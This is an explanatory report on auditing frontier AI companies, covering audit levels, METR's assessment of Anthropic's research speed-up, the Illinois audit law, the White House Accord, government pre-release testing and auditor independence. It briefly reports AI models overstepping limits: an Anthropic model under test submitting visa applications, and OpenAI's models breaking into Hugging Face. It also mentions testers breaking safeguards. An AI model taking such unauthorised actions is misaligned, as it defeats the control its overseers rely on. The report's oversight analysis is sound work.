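Suppose an auditor reports at the end of March that a company's chatbot cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. In April the company adds a tool that lets the chatbot run programs on the internet. Throughout this period, employees have also been using a more capable, unreleased model with fewer safeguards. The March finding was correct, but anyone who uses it in May to judge the company as a whole overlooks the new tool and the internal model.

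An audit at any of the four levels could have produced the March finding, though a higher-level audit would have given more certainty. The levels differ much more in how an auditor would deal with the other two facts.

The tool goes live in April, after a typical AAL-1 audit has ended, so the auditor would not notice it. An AAL-2 audit includes some monitoring of whether the deployed system still matches the one being examined. The auditor would probably see the change if the audit ran into the summer, but not if it ended in March. At AAL-3, automated monitoring should raise an alert when the tool goes live, and at AAL-4 it should do so even if the company tries to hide the change. An alert would mean only that nobody has tested the chatbot with the tool, not that the tool is dangerous.

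The internal model is harder to find. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could miss it even if the company hid nothing, because the model is outside the audit's scope. An AAL-2 auditor might find it in the computing records or hear about it in an interview, but could also sample the wrong records. At AAL-3 every model is in scope, and compute accounting should expose a major undeclared training run. If the company had corrupted those accounts, only an AAL-4 audit would have a good chance of finding the model.

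Expiry conditions help when a company adds a tool after an audit. The March report could specify that its finding applies to a particular version of the model, with named safeguards and a fixed list of tools, and lapses if any of these changes materially. Giving the model the ability to run programs would then suspend the finding until the auditor had tested the new setup. This works only if the auditor learns of the change, so the company has to report it or the auditor needs a monitoring system that detects it.

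An expiry condition would not help with the internal model, which already existed in March and did not change afterward. To avoid misleading anyone, the auditor would have had to include the internal model in the audit's scope or say prominently that the audit covered only the chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different parts of a company at different intervals, because they change at different speeds. Governance and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated systems would monitor settings and model behaviour continuously. Information security and aviation already have certificates that depend on conditions staying the same, but AI companies may update their systems far more often than an airline changes its operations.

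Nobody has yet agreed how big a change has to be to count as material. If every edit to a chatbot's instructions suspended the finding, it might not last a week, but if only a new model did, the April tool would not suspend it. A fixed end date is cruder, but it at least stops a company from citing an old audit indefinitely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One example is METR's assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for each new model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

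According to a summary reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic let METR see information including test scores for unreleased models, historical data on training methods, computing use, headcount, staff surveys and the amount of code that employees produced. METR also held about 15 interviews, which avoided particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. METR met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Their expertise was probably essential, but METR was therefore relying on Anthropic to help interpret Anthropic's data.

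METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. It saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

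Access to unreleased models made a difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had data on three internal models that finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, an assessor who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. That would have been an abstraction error of the first kind described above, because it would have treated the public models as representative of everything the company had built.

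The public can check only part of METR's audit of Anthropic. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go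 faster. Both reasons are plausible, but only someone with the full report, such as a regulator given access, could tell how much of the removed text they justify.

A companion review shows what an assessor can learn by comparing public and private documents. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the evidence supported.

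In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR has also found problems with much less access. When it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's earlier February risk report, METR was given five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One criticism was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. Spotting this did not require access to the model weights, and a careful reader of the public report might have noticed some of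 it.

The November assessment went beyond a basic AAL-1 audit in some ways, with eleven weeks of work, extensive internal data and interviews. But METR was studying the pace of research and did not set out to check whether Anthropic's safeguards work or whether its releases followed its framework. METR also relied mainly on data that Anthropic supplied, so it could not rule out deception. McCandlish says Anthropic has separately committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. That would be closer to AAL-3 if they stay for years and can look wherever they choose.

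## Who requires audits and government testing

No law obliged Anthropic to let METR examine its research, and the company could have said no. Outside checking becomes more dependable if a legislature requires it, if companies publicly promise it, or if a government tests the models itself. The United States tried all three between June and September 2026:

| | Illinois Act | White House Accord | June executive order |
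|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted law | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Order to federal agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | An internal team, and an auditor the company hires | The federal government |
| What they check | Whether the developer follows its framework and meets its disclosure duties | Whether safety controls work as intended | National security risks of unreleased models |
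| Timing | Audits from January 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Signed in June 2026 |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Whatever the company chooses to publish | The testing framework was still confidential in September 2026 |

### The Illinois audit clause

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Smaller frontier developers are exempt, however capable their models are.

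The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. That section also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks whether it has kept the commitments it made there. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor would look at that description. The auditor need not check whether the developer reported a particular incident on time, because incident reporting is in another section.

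Most of this work is verification. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention access to models or interviews with staff. In the earlier weapons test example, the auditor could compare the test logs with the release date and report that the company had kept its promise, without assessing whether the test was any good.

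The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and for security reasons it can ban note-taking or let the auditor read material only on its premises. The Act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist in any detail for frontier AI.

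The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to prevent more. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

The developer keeps the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the same grounds as its other published documents. The law firm Cooley doesn't mention these redactions in its summary, which describes officials as receiving "the audit report". Another clause exempts any unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to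 have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

Suppose the auditor finds that the developer released a model with its weapons tests half finished. The developer could remove the details of the tests on public-safety grounds. An official might then learn of the deviation but be unable to judge how serious it was. This looks like the weakest part of the clause, and it would be easy to fix. The same agency already receives confidential summaries of internal risks, and the developer could send it the full audit report under the same protections.

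The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that hires an auditor late in 2028 might not publish anything until 2029.

### Laws that stop short of an audit

New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit. The bill as introduced would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, but the final version dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, a December 2025 summary on the legal website Mondaq still lists an annual independent audit among the Act's requirements.

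The amended text shows that MultiState is right. It replaces the earlier article with a new one that, in the New York State Senate's copy, does not require an audit. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company that barely used them could probably meet both duties by saying so. The state's new AI office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, but the text does not expressly allow it to order audits.

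California has begun by addressing the supply of auditors. Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 deals with standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers under a government licence or registration, and AB 1405 creates the registry of evaluators. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns IVOs. These laws help developers find a credible assessor, but they are no substitute for a duty to hire one.

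Illinois has therefore created demand for auditors without a system for approving them, while California has a system for approving auditors but has created little demand for them. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors might be able to learn what else they need by 2028. A developer looking for an auditor in Illinois could reasonably start with California's registry.

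Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the supply. Under the Code, outsiders evaluate the model, whereas under Illinois's approach they check the company's conduct, so a developer that did both would learn more than it would from either alone.

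### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

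1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls separately.
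4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods auditors should use or whether anyone must publish the results. If a company announced that it had passed an audit, the public might have no other evidence that it had.

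The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. (The White House's list for that meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI.) Under the schedule described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

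This is fast by the standards of legislation, and a year ahead of the first required audits in Illinois. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The order is also awkward, because companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, and the board committee may meet before any auditor has reported to it.

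Even the auditor's task is unsettled. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are working. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models themselves. An auditor who monitors the models shouldn't also judge whether that monitoring is good enough.

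The companies may clarify some of this themselves. TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. They know the systems best, but they would also help write the standards that their own auditors apply.

In practice the task force has acted partly as a supervisor. In October it told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). But its role may be short-lived. Two days after giving that instruction, it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets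 to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last deadline.

### What an internal audit team adds

The accord's second layer resembles internal audit, which is standard in banks and large public companies. Internal auditors are employees, but they don't run the activities they examine, and they normally report to a board committee so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress their findings.

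The main advantage of internal auditors is that they work at the company all year. An external auditor might discover in the autumn that the developer in the earlier example skipped its weapons test in the spring. An internal auditor could notice that the test was unfinished in the week before the release, while the board still had time to delay it. Internal auditors can also see material that the company considers too sensitive for outsiders, and can check a month later whether managers fixed a problem as they promised.

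Internal audit teams also make external audits cheaper. An outside auditor who trusts the internal team's records can check a sample of them and spend the remaining time on harder questions. Illinois auditors must assess a developer's internal controls, and a company with an internal audit team will have much better evidence to show them.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers, and they usually cannot tell the public what they find. If the board ignores them, a whistleblower complaint may be their only remaining option. The value of internal auditors therefore depends on whether the board committee is independent in practice and asks for their reports directly.

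The accord also leaves the internal team's role in repairs unclear. The team must ensure both that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated". Following up on repairs is ordinary internal audit, but if the team designs the repairs, it will later be auditing its own work. A company could avoid this by leaving repairs to the staff who run the controls and having the internal team confirm that the repairs worked.

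### What developers say about mandatory audits

Leading developers support audits in principle. The accord's signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, called its controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and committed to them whether or not the law requires them, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to write these steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the layers of audit and review should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

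OpenAI has gone further and published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for presenting as a list obligations that really form a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". Most proposals for audits have the same problem. A legally required audit will mean little unless someone has trained the auditors and agreed what counts as a pass before the requirement takes effect.

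The objections are mostly about how a mandate would work. One is that companies would have to follow a different law in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork" and notes that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. This is not yet much of a problem for audits, because Illinois is the only state that requires them. The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by meeting any equivalent federal standard that appears. The White House Accord would not qualify, because the substitute must cover incident reporting as well as audits.

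Legal exposure is a more serious worry. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by revealing weak governance, unresolved risks or gaps between policy and practice, and that the findings could be used as evidence in court. Audits are largely meant to reveal such problems, so this is hardly a reason to avoid them, but it could change how companies behave. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. If staff began routing candid discussions of risk through lawyers, auditors would have fewer records to review.

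A regulator could reduce that incentive by being more lenient about problems a company finds and fixes than about problems it hides. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one, as a cheaper precaution.

### Government testing before release

Governments can also do the testing themselves. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that sets up a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily, as Newsday (2026) reported. Certain operators of critical infrastructure also get early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access could give a power company time to fix its systems before attackers can use a new model that is good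 at finding software flaws.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Trump had also worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. Since a leading model may be out of date within months, a three-month wait would hurt its developer.

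CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already had agreements with several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models in 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release reviews in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Microsoft is not one of the accord's six signatories, so the voluntary arrangements do not all cover the same companies.

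The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, does similar work under voluntary arrangements. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and try to break developers' safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

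These examples come from a company that was happy to publicise them, and outsiders know much less about tests that went badly. The framework behind the June order was confidential, and in September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The test questions need to stay secret, but it would be much safer to publish the list of risks the government tests for and what happens when a model does badly.

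### When the agency runs out of time

If the agency is short of staff, the 30-day limit on testing could expire before it has tested a model. For example, if two developers submit models in the same week and only one team can run the biology tests, one model could go on sale untested. The public may then assume that the government found nothing wrong with it. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the developer has no duty to wait. A company could time a release to coincide with a busy period, though there is no evidence that any has.

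Developers can reasonably reply that, without a time limit, an understaffed agency could hold back every new model indefinitely, including harmless ones, and a government that disliked a company could delay its models without giving a reason.

Rule-makers have to decide whether a model can ship by default if the testing period ends before the agency has finished. If the agency is understaffed, letting the model ship exposes the public to untested risks, while holding it back delays the developer. As a compromise, they could let the agency extend the period once, for a stated reason, and only for models that early tests suggest may be dangerous. The agency should also publish which tests it completed. Even under the voluntary system, that would at least stop anyone from presenting an unfinished test as a clean result.

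### Private auditors or public testers

Private firms and government bodies are both short of staff who understand frontier models well enough to test them. Private firms can usually pay more and hire faster, but a government body can offer access to unreleased models from several competing developers, which many researchers would find hard to get elsewhere.

Governments have a clear advantage in testing what models know about weapons. A private tester can tell that a model's answer about a nuclear device sounds expert, but may not know whether the crucial details are right, because governments classify them. A tester with security clearance can check them, but may then be unable to explain the result to the public, or even to everyone at the company who needs to act on it.

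A month may be enough to test a model's abilities, but it is too short to audit a company thoroughly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered only the pace of research. Annual audits allow more time, but several new models may come out between audits, and the auditor may not discover a missed test until long after the release.

Private auditors and public testers can also become too close to the companies they check. A private auditor may want the client's business next year. A public tester with voluntary access has a similar problem, because a developer that dislikes a harsh report can decline to share its next model. Government bodies also face political pressure. The fate of the 90-day draft suggests that well-connected opponents can change the terms before testing begins.

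Government testers seem better placed to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, while private auditors seem better suited to the slower work of checking whether a company keeps its promises. A government that relied on private auditors would still need enough experts of its own to notice a poor audit.

Neither auditors nor government testers have much power to act on what they find. An auditor in Illinois can report that a developer broke its framework, but only the attorney general can take the developer to court. A CAISI tester who discovers a dangerous ability can warn the company, but the June order gives the tester no power to stop the release. Congress could change this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has provisions on both CAISI and independent verification, but no such bill has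 become law.

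## Whether auditors can be independent, and who pays them

Suppose the developer in the earlier example must hire an auditor every year. It asks three firms how they would treat a weapons test that staff finished a week after the release. One firm would report a material deviation, while another would mention a minor delay. The developer hires the lenient firm, so the strict one loses the fee and has a good reason to relax its standards by the following year. The lenient firm knows that the developer can replace it if its next report is harsher.

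In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied audits in nine industries and drew on earlier research to describe the typical auditor in each kind of arrangement. They expect auditors chosen by their clients to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again. This can happen without anyone taking a bribe or lying. Illinois's independence rules leave the incentive to be lenient in place, because the developer can still replace its auditor.

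### What went wrong in finance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If someone at an agency thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The US government had certified the agencies, but that made little difference. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

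*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that support this explanation. One found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

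Auditors can also lose business by being too lenient, but usually only after a disaster. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had approved. Prosecutors had also charged Andersen with obstructing justice, so its clients were reacting to more than a bad audit. Since then, according to Scholl, governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He contrasts Andersen's fate with the $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. If there were only three or four competent AI auditors, a regulator would face the same problem, because closing one could leave several developers without an auditor.

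### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator.

The written rules were already strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors. The average payment that plants reported was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

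Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
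3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

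Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants still under the old system, so they could compare the honesty of the two groups:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
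| Dust readings that back-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the dust limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them. The improvement therefore came mostly from the new incentives, not from better auditors.

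About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their highest readings are capped. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The way the regulator used penalties probably explains this. It kept the harshest ones, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for readings many times the limit, so other plants risked less from an honest report.

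A second experiment in the same project increased government inspections from about two a year to about four. According to the project's policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because any punishment was still several steps away from the inspection.

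The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

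AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the remedy would need adapting. In Gujarat a second engineer could measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same equipment. An AI regulator could similarly have a second team rerun a sample of model tests. An auditor's view of whether a safety team had enough authority would be harder to check, since two honest auditors might disagree. A back-check could still show whether the auditor had read the records and interviewed the people it cited.

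A frontier AI regulator might also have only a few audit firms to assign, whereas forty-two worked in the first year of the experiment. Each developer would soon know them all, and with so few clients, an auditor could hardly afford to lose one. That makes assignment by the regulator more valuable, because a developer could no longer take away the auditor's income. A small market might in principle also make auditors more careful of their reputations, but Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without regulation.

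An auditor also needs longer to understand a frontier developer than a textile plant. The same researchers suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients. A single fixed term of perhaps three years, with no chance of reappointment, would give the auditor time to learn how the company works and less reason to please it.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want to keep competition between auditors and have the government supervise it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such a "regulatory market" in 2023. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to achieve them. Each developer would choose and pay one of these organisations. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has developed a similar plan for the independent verification organisations (IVOs) in California's new law. Developers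 would join voluntarily and gain partial protection from lawsuits, and an IVO that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence. According to Scholl, Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on developers, while Fathom's IVOs could only withhold certification, which would mean giving up their own income.

Supporters hope competing IVOs would improve the science of testing faster than a government agency could. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also thinks technical experts should establish the facts separately from the political decision about what to do with them. He accepts that unsupervised evaluators might depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but argues that government licensing would prevent this. Fathom helped draft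 the IVO provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, and OpenAI supports the provision.

Scholl expects the opposite result. He argues that once an IVO has met the government's minimum standard, it can win clients only by being faster and cheaper. AI customers may not demand more than the minimum, because most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Someone buying a building, by contrast, wants strict fire rules because they might be inside when it burns. Regulators could assign IVOs at random, as some proposed for rating agencies, but Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition meant to improve them.

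His objection is strongest for rare disasters. If the government judged IVOs by whether their clients' models contributed to a biological attack, a careless IVO could have a perfect record for years. But the dilemma over random assignment looks less severe given the Gujarat experiment, where auditors had no clients to win and could still earn more by being accurate. A regulator could likewise assign IVOs at random, check a sample of their work, and give the most accurate ones better pay or more assignments. IVOs would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer.

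### How well each remedy would work

**Assignment by government** has the best evidence behind it. Regulators would need to choose from auditors qualified for the particular developer, since an expert in biological risks may be a poor judge of computer security. Choosing at random would also protect developers from officials who might otherwise pick a hostile auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the milder step of using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. This would be easier to introduce but would leave the choice with the company.

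**Pooled fees**, paid to auditors from a central fund, work poorly if developers still choose their auditors, because an auditor has to please the developer to be chosen again. Companies that set their own contributions to the fund could also cut them after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Research funders provided the money for the Gujarat experiment, so it did not test a levy on the audited companies.

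Anthropic has said that pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long term. For now, it directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

METR relies on donations instead of fees from developers. It does not accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but it does receive model access and computing credits from the companies. It therefore still depends on developers for access, as government testers do.

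Evaluators funded by donations may also lack independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, because many of its members share staff and board members and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Donors worried about human extinction have little reason to want lenient reports, so this bias differs from the one in Gujarat and might even favour alarming conclusions. Because such evaluators share people and a source of funding, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

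**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, so that auditors can't judge recent colleagues or be lenient toward a future employer. A broad rule would exclude much of the available expertise. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A narrower rule could let former employees audit any developer except the one they recently left.

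Auditors can grow too friendly with staff they see every day, and cooling-off periods would not prevent this. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that embedded evaluators would get a desk, join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. He also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would not solve the problem. Rotating auditors would help, but each new one would have to learn the company from scratch.

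Disclosing financial ties is easy and should be routine, but readers learn from it only that a conflict exists. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A reader who knows about the partnership can treat Accenture's findings with more caution, but cannot tell how much the partnership affected them. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Banning such ties would be more effective than disclosing them where another qualified evaluator is available.

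Brundage and colleagues propose an **"auditor of auditors"**, a non-profit body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates poor work and imposes fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported the idea.

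The board's record is mixed. Its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose many riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result after two decades of supervision. The board has also had trouble protecting its independence. The SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired. An equivalent body for AI would need to make its inspectors wait before joining a firm they had inspected, and to keep secret which audits it planned to inspect.

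### Too few people to do the work

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers have thousands of employees and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC. METR supplied two employees and a contractor to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

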